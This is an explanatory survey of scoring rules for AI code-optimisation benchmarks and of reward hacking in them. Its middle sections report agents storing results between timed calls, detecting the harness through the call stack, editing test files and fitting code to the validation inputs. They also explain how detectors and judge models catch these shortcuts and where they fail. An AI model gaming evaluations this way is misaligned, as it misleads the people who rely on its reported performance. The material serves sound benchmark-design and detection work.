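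ENAMEL's overall score, eff@k, is the expected score of the best of k attempts. Suppose four attempts at a task score 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.9, and k is 2. The best score is 0.9 in three of the six possible pairs, 0.4 in two and 0 in one, so eff@2 is (3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.4) / 6, or about 0.58. Averaging over all pairs gives a steadier estimate than drawing one pair at random. With one attempt per problem, GPT-4 solved 83.1% of the problems, but its eff@1 was only 0.454.

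### Eight systems on two leaderboards

In their July 2026 audit, Chen and colleagues tested how much the scoring rule affects real rankings. They examined the eight systems that appeared on both the GSO and SWE-fficiency leaderboards by the end of April 2026. All eight used the OpenHands agent software. They also rescored the SWE-fficiency results with a minimum ratio of 0.5 instead of 0.001.

| Model | GSO | SWE-fficiency | SWE-fficiency with minimum 0.5 | Tasks faster than the expert (of 498) |
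|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1st (41.2%) | 3rd (0.155) | 1st (0.952) | 258 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2nd (27.5%) | 4th (0.148) | 2nd (0.944) | 259 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3rd (26.5%) | 1st (0.225) | 3rd (0.904) | 212 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4th (18.6%) | 7th (0.102) | 4th (0.888) | 235 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5th (14.7%) | 5th (0.116) | 7th (0.767) | 164 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6th (9.8%) | 6th (0.106) | 6th (0.818) | 185 |
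| GPT-5 | 7th (6.9%) | 2nd (0.157) | 5th (0.867) | 228 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8th (3.9%) | 8th (0.031) | 8th (0.613) | 38 |

Among eight systems, the official GSO and SWE-fficiency leaderboards rank 9 of the 28 pairs in opposite order. GPT-5 is in five of those nine pairs because it ranks seventh on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency.

Some of the disagreements involve small differences in score. On GSO, GPT-5.2 solves 28 tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 solves 27. GSO has only 102 tasks, so a score of about 27% has a margin of error of roughly 9 percentage points if we treat the tasks as a random sample of optimisation problems. On SWE-fficiency, GPT-5 leads Opus 4.6 by about 1%.

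The benchmarks also contain different tasks, so Chen and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the tasks from that of the formula. When they scored the SWE-fficiency results by GSO's rule, disagreements with the GSO ranking fell from 9 to 6, and the rank correlation (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones) rose from 0.45 to 0.76. The formula therefore explains part of the mismatch. But when they scored the GSO results by SWE-fficiency's rule, disagreements with the official SWE-fficiency ranking rose to 11 and the correlation fell to 0.24. If the formula were the main cause, this change should also have brought the rankings closer. Chen and colleagues suggest that the harmonic rule is very sensitive to individual results.

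### How much weight do the worst tasks carry?

A task's weight in SWE-fficiency's score is its share of the total at the bottom of the fraction:

weight = (1/SR of this task) ÷ (sum of 1/SR over all tasks)

The calculation applies the 0.001 minimum to every ratio. If all the ratios were equal, ten tasks would carry 2% of the weight. Chen and colleagues found that the ten worst tasks carried 58.5% to 82.8% of the weight, depending on the system. The five worst carried 31.4% to 73.1%, and the worst task carried 6.3% to 33.6%.

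The 33.6% figure is for Claude Opus 4.5, which had a ratio of 0.00134 on one task. Matching the expert on that task would have raised its score from 0.225 to about 0.34. Ma and colleagues introduced the minimum of 0.001 to keep near-zero ratios from dominating the harmonic mean, but it is too low to do so.

The headline scores are also easy to misread. Ma and colleagues report that agents achieve on average less than 0.23 times the expert's speedup. Yet Opus 4.5, the best system in their paper, had a median ratio of 0.986 in the audit, so on a typical task its code was almost as fast as the expert's. Both figures are correct, because the low average comes mostly from a few tasks on which the expert's gain was huge and the model's was small or nil.

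The formula can also rank a system below one that does worse on most measures. In Ma and colleagues' results, GPT-5.2 beat the expert on 52% of tasks and failed the tests on 11%. GPT-5 beat the expert on 46% and failed the tests on 18%, but scored higher, 0.157 to 0.148.

Timing noise has little effect on these scores, since repeated measurements of the same patches differed by well under 1%. A new attempt by the same model could change the score much more, because it might succeed or fail on one of the heavily weighted tasks. There is a hint of this in Ma and colleagues' paper. In the main results, Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 0.041, GPT-5 mini 0.039 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.024. In the test of repeated measurements, the same three models with the same agent software score 0.008, 0.021 and 0.048, reversing their order. The difference may come from new attempts or from a change in the harness.

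Chen and colleagues chose a minimum of 0.5 to make rewards and penalties symmetrical. Beating the expert lowers the denominator by at most 1, and with this minimum the worst failure raises it by at most 1. The change moved six of the eight systems to a different rank and reversed the order of 8 of the 28 pairs. The new ranking is closer to those based on the median ratio or the number of tasks on which each system beat the expert. In the ten-task example, the same change would raise Model C's score from 0.01 to 0.91 and put it ahead of Model A.

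They don't propose 0.5 as the correct value, and it has a drawback. The typical expert patch in SWE-fficiency makes the code about 2.3 times as fast, so unchanged code has a ratio of about 0.44, which the rule would raise to 0.5. A candidate that reached half the expert's speed would then score no higher than one that broke the code. Even a submission that failed every task would score at least 0.5.

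### Thresholds or proportional scores?

A pass rate is easy to understand. Claude Opus 4.6's 41.2% on GSO means it came close to or exceeded the expert's speed on 42 of 102 tasks. Every task counts the same, so failing one task, however badly, lowers the score by only 0.98 percentage points.

GSO's rule is simple, but it ignores both partial gains and gains beyond the expert's. A model that improved from 30% to 90% of the expert's speed on every task would still score zero. Results close to the threshold can also change between measurements.

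Ma and colleagues also argue against pass rates because they expect these scores to stay near 0% while the tasks are too hard, then rise quickly towards 100%, after which they no longer separate good systems from better ones.

A harmonic mean of speedup ratios only partly avoids this problem. If a model's code matched the expert's speed on half the tasks and ran ten times as fast as the expert's on the other half, its score would be 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or 1.82. Running a thousand times as fast on that second half would raise the score only to 2.00. The score keeps rising only if the model improves on nearly all the tasks, including the ones where it is weakest. The harmonic mean is therefore useful for judging whether a system can be trusted with any slow workload, but it gives little weight to the large speedups that would show whether the system ever finds better optimisations than people do.

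### Which score to use, and what to report with it

Chen and colleagues recommend choosing the rule to match the use, since some users need a heavy penalty for bad failures and others care more about the typical task. The scores described here suit different questions:

| Question | Suitable score | Figure to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| How often does a system do as well as an expert? | Share of tasks at 95% of expert speed | The same share at lower and higher thresholds |
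| How well does it do on a typical task? | Median speedup ratio | Share of tasks on which it broke the code |
| How bad are its worst results? | Harmonic mean of ratios with a low minimum | Weight of the ten worst tasks |
| How much time would it save a particular user? | Total time before ÷ total time after, using that user's own mix of workloads | Share of the total time that the tasks cover |

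For benchmarks without an expert solution, such as KernelBench, the same choices apply with the baseline's speed in place of the expert's.

Whichever score a benchmark reports first, readers also need to know how the formula treats failures and unsolved tasks, and how many attempts each system had. A margin of error would show which differences in rank are too small to be meaningful. Chen and colleagues also advise reporting separate results for tasks whose expert speedup has been confirmed on several types of machine.

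A table of results for every task is the most useful addition, because it lets others apply a different formula without rerunning the systems. GSO and SWE-fficiency publish these results, and the audit depended on them. Chen and colleagues had to leave SWE-Perf out of the comparison because it had no comparable public data.

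## How do models gain speed without optimising, and how is that caught?

Every scoring formula depends on the measured speedups being real, but a candidate can score well because it has a bug that the checker missed, is faster only on the visible workload, or exploits how the harness takes measurements.

The program that adds up the numbers from 1 to N shows the difference:

- A candidate with a bug might use the formula N(N+1)/2, whose overflow goes unnoticed in tests with small numbers.
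- A narrow optimisation might look up the answer in a table for N up to 1,000 and run the original loop for anything larger. It is correct wherever the original was, but no faster for large N.
- A candidate that exploits the harness might store its last answer. If the harness times the same N repeatedly, every call after the first takes almost no time, although a new N takes as long as before.

It can be hard to tell a bug from an exploit. Wafer's *Reward hacking in LLM-generated kernels* (2026) describes a GPU kernel, written by the company's own agent, that appeared to run 104.89 times as fast as PyTorch. The kernel was reading garbage from memory, and it passed every check until the team added one for whether repeated runs give the same output. Wafer calls this reward hacking, but a simple programming mistake could have produced the same code. The benchmark should reject the kernel either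 way, and the distinction matters only for conclusions about the model's honesty.

### Shortcuts and the checks that catch them

On SWE-fficiency, the most common shortcut is to store a result and reuse it. Suppose a workload takes 10 seconds and the harness calls it ten times with the same input. A candidate that stores its first result takes 10 seconds on the first call and almost no time on the rest, so its average is about 1 second and its measured speedup is about 10. With 20 calls, the speedup would be about 20. A warm-up call inflates the speedup further, because the result is already stored when timing starts.

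SWE-fficiency's harness automatically rejects candidates that reuse results across timing runs. It also rejects candidates that inspect the call stack, the list of functions currently running, to detect whether they are being evaluated. Ma and colleagues added these rules because agents tried both tricks while the harness was being developed.

Some patches still gain speed by storing results between calls. *PerfAgent* explains that the harness starts a new Python process for each evaluation but calls the workload many times within that process. *PerfAgent* tested a simple agent that used GPT-5.1 and received its patch's running time after each attempt. On a 100-task subset called SWE-fficiency-Lite, the agent reached 95% of the expert's speed on 62 tasks. A detector that combined SWE-fficiency's check with GSO's model judge labelled 18 of these patches as shortcuts, and 14 of the 18 stored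 results or kept some other state between calls. In one pandas task, the workload repeatedly removes missing values from the same table, and the patch stored the first result.

The team then gave the agent a script that timed only the first run, and the number of shortcuts fell from 18 to 3. The raw success rate fell from 62% to 49%, but the rate excluding shortcuts hardly changed, from 44% to 46%. Timing a single run added little noise, less than 3% of the running time on average. A harness that needs repeated runs could instead use a new input for each call.

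Other shortcuts call for different checks:

| Shortcut | Example | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored results | pandas patch that keeps the first cleaned table | time only the first call, or change the input between calls |
| Postponed work | Matplotlib patch that records an angle and leaves the rotation for later | make the timed workload use the result |
| Code fitted to the test inputs | patch that assumes the workload's array shapes or data types | hidden workloads with other inputs |
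| Removed behaviour | `groupby.apply` returning its input table unchanged | compare the timed run's output with the baseline's, and test other callers |
| Altered evaluation files | NumPy patch that edits related test files | restore the original files before testing |
| Detecting the harness | code that runs differently when it is being timed | search for call-stack inspection |

Developers often update tests along with code, so an edited test file isn't necessarily a sign of cheating. The harness can run its own copies of the tests, which makes it unnecessary to decide whether an edit was cheating.

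SWE-fficiency times code on one set of inputs and checks correctness on another, so a patch can change the output of the timed run without failing a test. In one xarray task, the timed workload prints large arrays. For very large arrays, the agent's patch formatted only the first and last rows. The repository's tests still passed because none of them used arrays that big. Checking the output of the timed run as well would close this gap.

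Publishing the evaluation code makes a harness easier to exploit. In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues describe open GPU kernel competitions in which entries manipulated the timer or achieved physically impossible scores. Their system, KernelGuard, screens entries from people and AI agents in live competitions.

### GSO's HackDetector

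Because many shortcuts pass every test, GSO also has a language model review the code. Shetty and Jain (2025), in *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them*, describe the system, called HackDetector:

1. It assembles a case file containing the tests, the expert's patch, the model's patch and a short rubric that separates improvement from gaming.
2. GPT-5 reads the file several times independently, each time giving a verdict and its reasons.
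3. The majority verdict becomes the label, and the share of votes for it becomes the confidence score.

Across recent frontier models, HackDetector labelled an average of 30% of attempts as shortcuts. Shortcuts that passed the correctness tests made up 18% of all attempts, so the tests missed about three in five shortcuts. For OpenAI's o3, shortcuts that passed made up as much as 30% of attempts.

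These figures may not hold for the latest models. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) discusses a December report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

Shortcuts affect GSO's score less than the 30% suggests, because many of them don't reach 95% of the expert's speed. GSO's leaderboard now includes a "hack-adjusted" score, which doesn't count successes that the detector flags. *PerfAgent* reports scores before and after a similar adjustment, using its combined detector:

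| Agent software and model | GSO | SWE-fficiency-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, GPT-5.1 | 20.6% → 19.6% | 27% → 26% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 | 18.6% → 17.7% | 39% → 39% |
| PerfAgent, GPT-5.1 | 44.1% → 39.2% | 75% → 74% |
| OpenHands, Kimi-K2 | 9.8% → 3.9% | 26% → 22% |
| PerfAgent, Kimi-K2 | 10.8% → 5.9% | 46% → 32% |

With OpenHands on GSO, the adjustment removes one of GPT-5.1's 21 successes and six of Kimi-K2's ten. Timing only the first run does not fully solve the problem. PerfAgent does this when it gives feedback to the model, but the detector still flagged 14 of its 46 successes with Kimi-K2 on SWE-fficiency-Lite.

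### How far can the detector be trusted?

Shetty and Jain tuned HackDetector by manually checking hundreds of the shortcuts it had flagged. This can reveal false alarms, but finding missed shortcuts would require checking patches that the detector had cleared. They give no rate for either kind of error, and without those rates the true share of shortcuts is uncertain:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

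Suppose the detector flags 30% of attempts as shortcuts. If it detects 90% of shortcuts and wrongly flags 10% of legitimate attempts, the true share of shortcuts is 25%. If it detects 70% of shortcuts and wrongly flags 2% of legitimate attempts, the true share is 41%.

Voting reduces only random errors. If each of five votes had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong about 6% of the time. But all five votes come from the same model reading the same file. If the rubric is unclear about a certain kind of fast path, all five could be wrong in the same way, and the confidence score would still be 100%.

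False alarms matter most for models with low scores. If two of the six Kimi-K2 successes that the detector rejected were legitimate, the adjusted score would be 5.9% instead of 3.9%. *PerfAgent* reports a manual review of every flagged patch, but warns that a model judge may still flag legitimate fast paths or miss subtle exploits.

Some evidence suggests that model judges work well in clear cases. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in a setting where they could easily hard-code answers or edit the test files. A model judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous reward hacking, and adding held-out tests improved detection only slightly. Optimisation patches are often less clear-cut, because storing a result can be either a cheat or a good design.

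A benchmark team could measure its detector's error rates by running it on examples that people have already labelled. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) provides 517 human-verified records of coding sessions, covering 54 categories of exploit. Outsiders can also review GSO's cases, because Shetty and colleagues released the evaluation logs and transcripts in December 2025.

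Shetty and Jain justify HackDetector by pointing out that tests can't detect intent. But a patch is also weak evidence of intent, as the Wafer kernel shows, and a benchmark score doesn't need to depend on intent. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* defines reward hacking by results: the agent improves an easily computed proxy measure without improving the true objective under more realistic evaluation. A judge can apply this definition by examining what the code does. If it flags a patch as possibly storing results, the harness can change the input between calls and check whether the speedup disappears. HackDetector relies on GPT-5, which is also on GSO's leaderboard, so it may be judging patches written by the same model. Adding judges from other companies would reduce the risk of a shared bias.

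Human review is slower than a judge model but can correct the model's mistakes. A person and a judge model audit every *KernelBench-Hard* result before it appears on the leaderboard. The judge model catches only some of the kernels that use 16-bit numbers instead of the required 8-bit format. Arledge has disqualified several apparently impressive results, and he publishes the full transcript of every run. His funding proposal sets aside $5,000 of a $15,000 budget for his own time, most of which he spends on these audits.

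### Why raw speedup is unsafe as a score

*PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven combinations of model and agent software on 12 long tasks. Each task is a C program, typically about 15,000 lines long, with deliberately added performance problems. The agents had to speed up the programs without failing hidden correctness tests.

The highest speedup that survived the checks was 23.5, but the raw results included speedups of 107.9, 110 and 492.8. The team investigated the outliers by reading the code and the records of the agents' work, and found seven shortcuts:

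- Four were "answer synthesis", where the program produces the expected answers without doing the required work. One of these also tampered with the output.
- Two were "semantic bypass", where the program skips behaviour that the task requires.
- One replaced a file that the build process was supposed to produce.

In one case, the agent studied how the validation code called the program, then rewrote the program to suit those calls without changing the validation code.

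Counting a single shortcut as valid could have changed which model ranked first. GPT-5.5 with the OpenCode agent software had a geometric mean speedup of 9.2 on its 11 valid tasks. Including the discarded speedup of 110 from its shortcut would have raised that mean to 11.3, above GLM-5.1's 9.9, the highest verified mean.

The team then repeated the other six attempts with stricter instructions. On a task about solving sparse systems of equations, GPT-5.5 with the Codex software and Kimi K2.6 with OpenCode had used the same kind of shortcut, which hid a large difference in what the two systems could do. In the new attempts, GPT-5.5 achieved a genuine speedup of 13.1 times, while Kimi's code ran at 0.99 times the original speed.

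Seven shortcuts in 84 attempts is not a reliable estimate of how often agents take shortcuts. The audit concentrated on extreme speedups, so it could have missed a shortcut that produced a believable fivefold speedup. Only one expert reviewed the suspicious cases, and each system had one attempt per task. Most of the shortcuts came from GPT-5.5, but Cui and colleagues treat this as an observation from a limited audit.

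### When is a fast path legitimate?

A fast path is extra code that handles some inputs more quickly and leaves the rest to the general method. Human experts write them too, and some expert patches in SWE-fficiency choose a faster routine based on the data's type. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fast path for pandas arrays without missing values was also ordinary engineering, since many real arrays have none.

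Other fast paths are correct but of little use. Ma and colleagues saw models add shortcuts for comparing an object with itself. If the workload happens to make that comparison, the measured speedup can be large, but few users would notice any difference.

Some of the patches the detector flagged are debatable. The Matplotlib patch made `rotate` record the new angle and postponed the matrix calculation until another function needed the result. The timed workload never used the result, so the calculation never ran. A user who rotates an object once and then draws it gains nothing, but one who rotates it ten times before drawing it could save nine calculations. Storing results can also save time for users who repeat an operation on the same data, provided the program discards the stored results when the data changes.

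Cui and colleagues propose checking whether an optimisation still gives a similar benefit when equivalent data replaces the benchmark's workload. They compare the problem with profile-guided optimisation, in which developers measure how people use a program and tune it for that use. A company that runs the same job every day has good reason to optimise for that job. A benchmark therefore has to specify whether it measures speed on one fixed workload or on a family of similar ones.

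A benchmark can use hidden workloads to apply this test without accusing anyone of cheating. On GSO, OpenHands succeeded on seven tasks where PerfAgent failed. In three of them, PerfAgent's patch was fast on the visible script but did less well on the hidden ones. SWE-fficiency has no hidden workloads, so an equally narrow patch could get full credit there. But hidden workloads help only if they differ from the visible one in a way that exposes the shortcut. For example, if they also repeat the same call with the same input, a stored result will still look like a speedup.

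Clear instructions can settle other cases. For the repeated attempts, Cui and colleagues told agents to treat the benchmark program as a black box, banned hard-coded answers and workload sizes, and warned that the final evaluation might use different data.

A small experiment outside code optimisation shows how much the wording of an instruction can matter. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that a chess game would test "your ability", and the model used a chess engine in all 20 attempts. When Hoang defined "your ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, it used the engine in none of five attempts. Five attempts are too few to rule out occasional use, but the change is far too large to be chance. At least some of the original engine use may have come from the ambiguous instruction.

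Instructions alone do not stop models from taking shortcuts. GSO's prompt includes an instruction to avoid tuning for the inputs shown, but HackDetector still labelled 30% of attempts as shortcuts.

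## What does a speedup score leave out?

A high speedup can mislead even when the optimisation is genuine, because faster code may use more memory, slow down other parts of the software or be harder to maintain. Researchers seldom check for such effects. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code. Only 70 of them measured any quality besides correctness and the one they were trying to improve.

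Suppose a program keeps a table of records. One workload looks records up and another updates them. Each takes 10 seconds, and memory use peaks at 200 MB. Two candidates speed up the lookups:

- Candidate A stores the result of every lookup in a cache, which cuts the lookup workload to 1 second. The cache raises peak memory to 2,000 MB. Every update must now also delete outdated results, so the update workload takes 15 seconds.
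- Candidate B searches the table more efficiently and stores nothing. Lookups take 4 seconds, and nothing else changes.

| Measure | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speedup on lookups | 10 | 2.5 | A |
| Speedup on updates | 0.67 | 1 | B |
| Geometric mean of the two speedups | 2.58 | 1.58 | A |
| Total time for one run of each | 16 s | 14 s | B |
| Peak memory | 2,000 MB | 200 MB | B |

A benchmark that times only the lookups gives A a much higher score. But A saves a user more time overall only if the lookup workload runs more than about 1.7 times as often as the update workload. A may not run at all on a machine with 1 GB of memory. Anyone who later adds a new kind of update also has to remember to clear the cache, which the table doesn't show.

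### Memory

GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency all leave memory use out of their scores. SWE-fficiency gives each evaluation 16 GB of memory, so candidate A's cache would not lower its score there.

*SWE-Opt*, called SWE-Pro in an earlier version, measures memory as well as time on 102 expert optimisations from pandas, scikit-learn and xarray. The harness tracks memory in a separate call, because the tracking itself slows the program. It records the peak above the starting level, and also the average over the run:

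average extra memory = (1/T) ∫ max(0, m(t) − m₀) dt

Here T is the running time, m(t) is the memory in use at time t, and m₀ is the starting level. A program that uses an extra 100 MB for one second and 10 MB for the next nine has a peak of 100 MB and an average of 19 MB.

Each cell in the table below gives the average improvement factor, followed by the share of tasks with a change large enough to distinguish from noise. The three models worked as agents and could explore the repository and run code.

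| | Running time | Peak memory | Average memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 15.5× (93.1%) | 171.3× (70.6%) | 619.2× (55.9%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.3× (14.7%) | 9.6× (2.0%) | 2,662× (2.9%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 1.29× (17.6%) | none | 1.11× (1.0%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.18× (14.7%) | none | 1.11× (1.0%) |

The percentages are more informative than the factors. Each factor is an arithmetic mean over only the tasks with a detectable change, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 can have a higher running-time factor than the experts even though its factor covers 15 tasks and theirs covers 95. Memory ratios can also become very large because the harness subtracts the starting memory level. A patch that cuts memory use above that level from 100 MB to 0.1 MB scores 1,000, and a few such patches could account for much of the experts' memory factor of 171.3. The experts detectably changed peak memory in 72 tasks,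 compared with two for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none for the other two models.

The agents' prompt listed all three measures, including memory, as objectives and warned against improving one by making another substantially worse. However, the agents could not see the performance tests, and none of the three models was a leading one by late 2026.

The same patch can also affect time and memory very differently. In an xarray task on rolling windows, Claude Sonnet 4.6 removed a repeated selection step. The speedup grew with input size and reached about 100x, while peak memory fell by a factor of about 16 at every size.

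*SWE-Opt* runs each task with several inputs, typically six. If performance clearly improves on some inputs and clearly worsens on others, it labels the result "conflicting" and leaves the task out of the average. The label is useful, but the average then doesn't reflect patches that help some users and hurt others.

### Effects on other workloads

Many scientific Python projects keep their own collections of speed tests, partly because a change that speeds up one function can slow another. *FORMULACODE* (Sehgal, Hou and colleagues, 2026) draws 957 tasks from 70 projects that do this. The tasks average 264.6 workloads each. The projects' developers wrote these workloads, and each one measures a single quantity, such as time or memory, for one operation. The score is the geometric mean of the improvements across all the workloads.

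An average over so many workloads dilutes both gains and losses. If a patch makes 10 of 265 workloads ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the mean is 10^(10/265), or 1.09. If it also makes 10 others take twice as long, the mean falls only to 1.06. This helps explain why the expert patches average just 1.104.

Sehgal and colleagues tested seven combinations of agent software and model on 108 of the tasks, using models from 2025 such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 Sonnet. All seven made the code faster on average, by factors of 1.035 to 1.099, but none matched the experts.

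The ranking by average speedup differed from the ranking by how each speedup compared with the expert's on the same task. Claude 4.0 Sonnet with the Terminus 2 software had the highest average speedup but came fourth in the comparison with experts. The same model with OpenHands came first in that comparison, despite having the second-lowest average speedup. According to the paper, large gains on easy tasks raise the average speedup, but experts tend to gain a lot on those tasks too.

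Sehgal and colleagues measured side effects by finding the worst result among the workloads in each task and averaging these results across tasks. The expert patches had the highest overall speedup but caused large slowdowns on some workloads. The researchers conclude that experts are better than agents at trading speed on one workload for speed on another.

Part of each "worst" result is probably noise. If measurements vary with a standard deviation of 3%, the worst of 265 will typically look about 8% slower even when the code hasn't changed. Noise affects agents and experts alike, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the size of the slowdowns. Maintainers had merged all the expert patches, so they either accepted the real slowdowns or didn't notice them.

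A slowdown in code that no workload runs doesn't affect the speedup score. The paper reports average coverage of 41% across the 265 workloads.

### Convenience bias

The work a patch will cause later is harder to measure than its memory use or side effects. Ma and colleagues call a pattern they saw in SWE-fficiency "convenience bias": models tend to make small edits that exploit an easy gain on particular inputs, while experts restructure the code so that it does less work for each element.

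An expert might move a loop from Python into compiled code, or add a small helper function that mirrors the existing logic. Models more often added a cache shared by a whole module, or a fast path that depends on attributes an object can gain or lose while the program runs. The models' edits can break more of the surrounding code than the expert's can.

The agents also tended to settle for the first gain they found. Those that beat the expert usually did so early, while the rest typically stopped after 30 to 50 of the 100 steps they were allowed.

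Convenience bias is the team's interpretation of patches they read, which they illustrate with examples. They didn't measure how often it occurs or have maintainers rate the patches with the writers' identities hidden. The speedup ratio can't reveal the pattern either, because a narrow edit sometimes beats the expert's. In the pandas task described earlier, where GPT-5 mini beat the expert at converting a series into a dictionary, its patch first copies all the values into a Python list. The list takes at least 8 bytes of memory per value, and SWE-fficiency doesn't count that memory.

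### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

A project's maintainers are well placed to judge such drawbacks because they will have to maintain the code. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written pull requests for three repositories in SWE-bench Verified. They could accept a patch or request changes, and if they requested changes, they gave the main reason as the patch not doing its job, breaking other code or being of too low quality. METR found that the maintainers would not have merged many of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests. These patches were bug fixes, but optimisation benchmarks also rely on automatic checks, so they could also pass patches that maintainers would not merge.

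Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) includes maintainers' standards in its score. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, drew the tasks from open-source projects and included performance optimisations and security patches. Each task has a list of criteria covering correctness, design and thoroughness. A patch that fails any criterion marked as blocking scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of all the criteria.

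When the new version of FrontierCode launched in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Grok 4.7 28.6%. SWE-2 came last with 23.9%, after placing third of the six models listed for the previous version, FrontierCode 1.1, with 50.0%. The new version has both stricter criteria and larger tasks, so the results don't show which change hurt SWE-2 more. They also combine all types of work, so they don't show how often maintainers would accept a model's optimisations.

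### Correct fixes that run slowly

Benchmarks that score only correctness, by contrast, leave out speed. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (Peng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the speed of bug-fix patches that had passed the tests. Four models attempted 339 problems from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench-Live, a newer collection. For 262 of the problems, at least two different patches were correct, counting the developer's own.

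The team used each problem's fail-to-pass test as a workload. They repeated the test enough times that the fastest patch took several seconds to run, then ran the whole measurement in five fresh processes. In 110 of the 262 cases (42%), the patches differed significantly in the number of instructions executed. At the 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 13 such cases.

The next table compares the models' success rates with the instruction counts of their patches. The second column covers the 90 cases that all four models solved and in which the patches differed significantly. A figure below 100% means the model's patch used fewer instructions than the developer's.

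| Model | Problems solved | Instructions relative to the developer's patch |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.3% | 98.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 83.2% | 101.7% |
| GPT-5.6 | 82.0% | 97.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81.4% | 97.9% |

Four of the six pairs of models change order between the two rankings, though Peng and colleagues describe the rankings as nearly reversed. With only four models, this is weak evidence of a general pattern. The average differences are also small. Over all 211 cases that the four models solved, each model's average is within about 1% of the developer's.

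Individual cases can differ much more. The astronomy library Astropy had a bug in a function that compares version numbers. Its developers had recently cut the library's import time from 0.28 to 0.16 seconds by dropping a package called `pkg_resources`, but they had also removed a step that cleaned up version strings. Without that step, comparing "0.12dev" with "0.12.2" caused an error.

The developer and DeepSeek restored the missing step, and the test took 48.8 billion instructions. Claude brought the heavy package back as a fallback, and the test took 64.9 billion. GPT and Qwen used the package for every comparison, and the test took 103.4 billion. All the patches passed the test, although three of the four models had undone part of an earlier design decision. The case stood out because of its instruction counts, but a person had to read the code and its history to explain what had gone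 wrong.

### Scores for better structure

Some rewrites aim to make code clearer, not faster. Refactoring means improving a program's structure while preserving its behaviour. As with optimisation, a refactoring benchmark needs a measure of success besides the tests. Three common measures are the number of lines, cyclomatic complexity and similarity to a human's version.

Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function. For simple code, it is the number of decisions plus one. Here is a function that sets an entry fee, followed by a rewrite:

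```python
def fee(age, member):           # original
    if age < 18:
        return 0
    if member:
        return 5
    return 10

def fee(a, m):                  # rewrite
    return (a >= 18) * (10 - 5 * m)
```

The rewrite cuts the function from six lines to two and its complexity from 3 to 1, but most people would find it harder to read, and adding a student rate would be awkward. It also behaves differently if `member` holds someone's years of membership. For an adult with two years, the original returns 5 and the rewrite returns 0.

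CodeBLEU measures how similar a program is to a reference by comparing the words, the syntax and the flow of data between variables. A wrong program can therefore score well. For example, if the reference computes the sum of the integers from 1 to N as N(N+1)/2, the formula N(N−1)/2 differs by one character but is wrong for every positive N. A correct program that is structured differently can score badly, even if a maintainer would prefer it to the reference.

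Kadam collects evidence that these weaknesses matter in practice. In a comparison of 787,562 pairs of human- and AI-written functions, complexity measures added little information beyond the functions' size. In another study, deleting code earned a perfect maintainability score.

Kadam's own experiments give a clearer example. One technique repeatedly showed a model the warnings from code-analysis tools and asked it to fix them. The alternative generated four solutions and kept the one ranked best, using a ranking that also drew on such warnings. With Gemma 4 31B, the repeated fixes cut maintainability warnings from 19.2 to 10.2 per thousand lines, but the judge model, Claude Opus 5.5, gave the code a lower average rating, 3.94 out of 5 instead of 4.48. The same happened with all four models tested.

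Newer refactoring benchmarks check for specific changes. *SWE-Refactor* (2026) contains 1,099 refactorings from real Java projects. A candidate succeeds only if it compiles, passes the tests and shows the required refactoring in its syntax tree, a structured form of the code. The benchmark separately reports CodeBLEU, which measures similarity to the human's version, so similarity alone isn't enough to succeed. DeepSeek-V3 completed 457 of the refactorings (41.6%), GPT-4o mini 438 (39.9%) and the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama 12 (1.1%). These are old models, and Kadam cites 39.4% for a Codex agent on the benchmark's compound refactorings, which combine several changes.

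*CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) separates carrying out a refactoring from deciding which one to do. Its checks trace how data moves through the code to confirm that a desirable pattern has replaced an undesirable one. Agents did well when the task described the refactoring in detail, but when it named only an area to improve, they often failed to find the change that the human developers had chosen. That doesn't always mean the agent's idea was worse, since there may be several good ways to restructure the same code. Agreement with the developers therefore measures shared taste, and the quality of the agent's own proposal has to be judged separately.

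### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to report time, memory and side effects separately. Readers can then apply their own priorities, but the benchmark no longer has a single ranking. Combining the measures into one score would restore the ranking, but it requires fixed trade-offs, such as how many megabytes of extra memory are acceptable to save one second. The right trade-off differs between a phone and a server.

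A Pareto comparison doesn't require weighting the measures against each other. One candidate beats another only if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. In the table at the start of this section, neither candidate beats the other. This outcome becomes more common as measures are added. If the measures were unrelated, one of two candidates would beat the other half the time with two measures, but only about 6% of the time with five.

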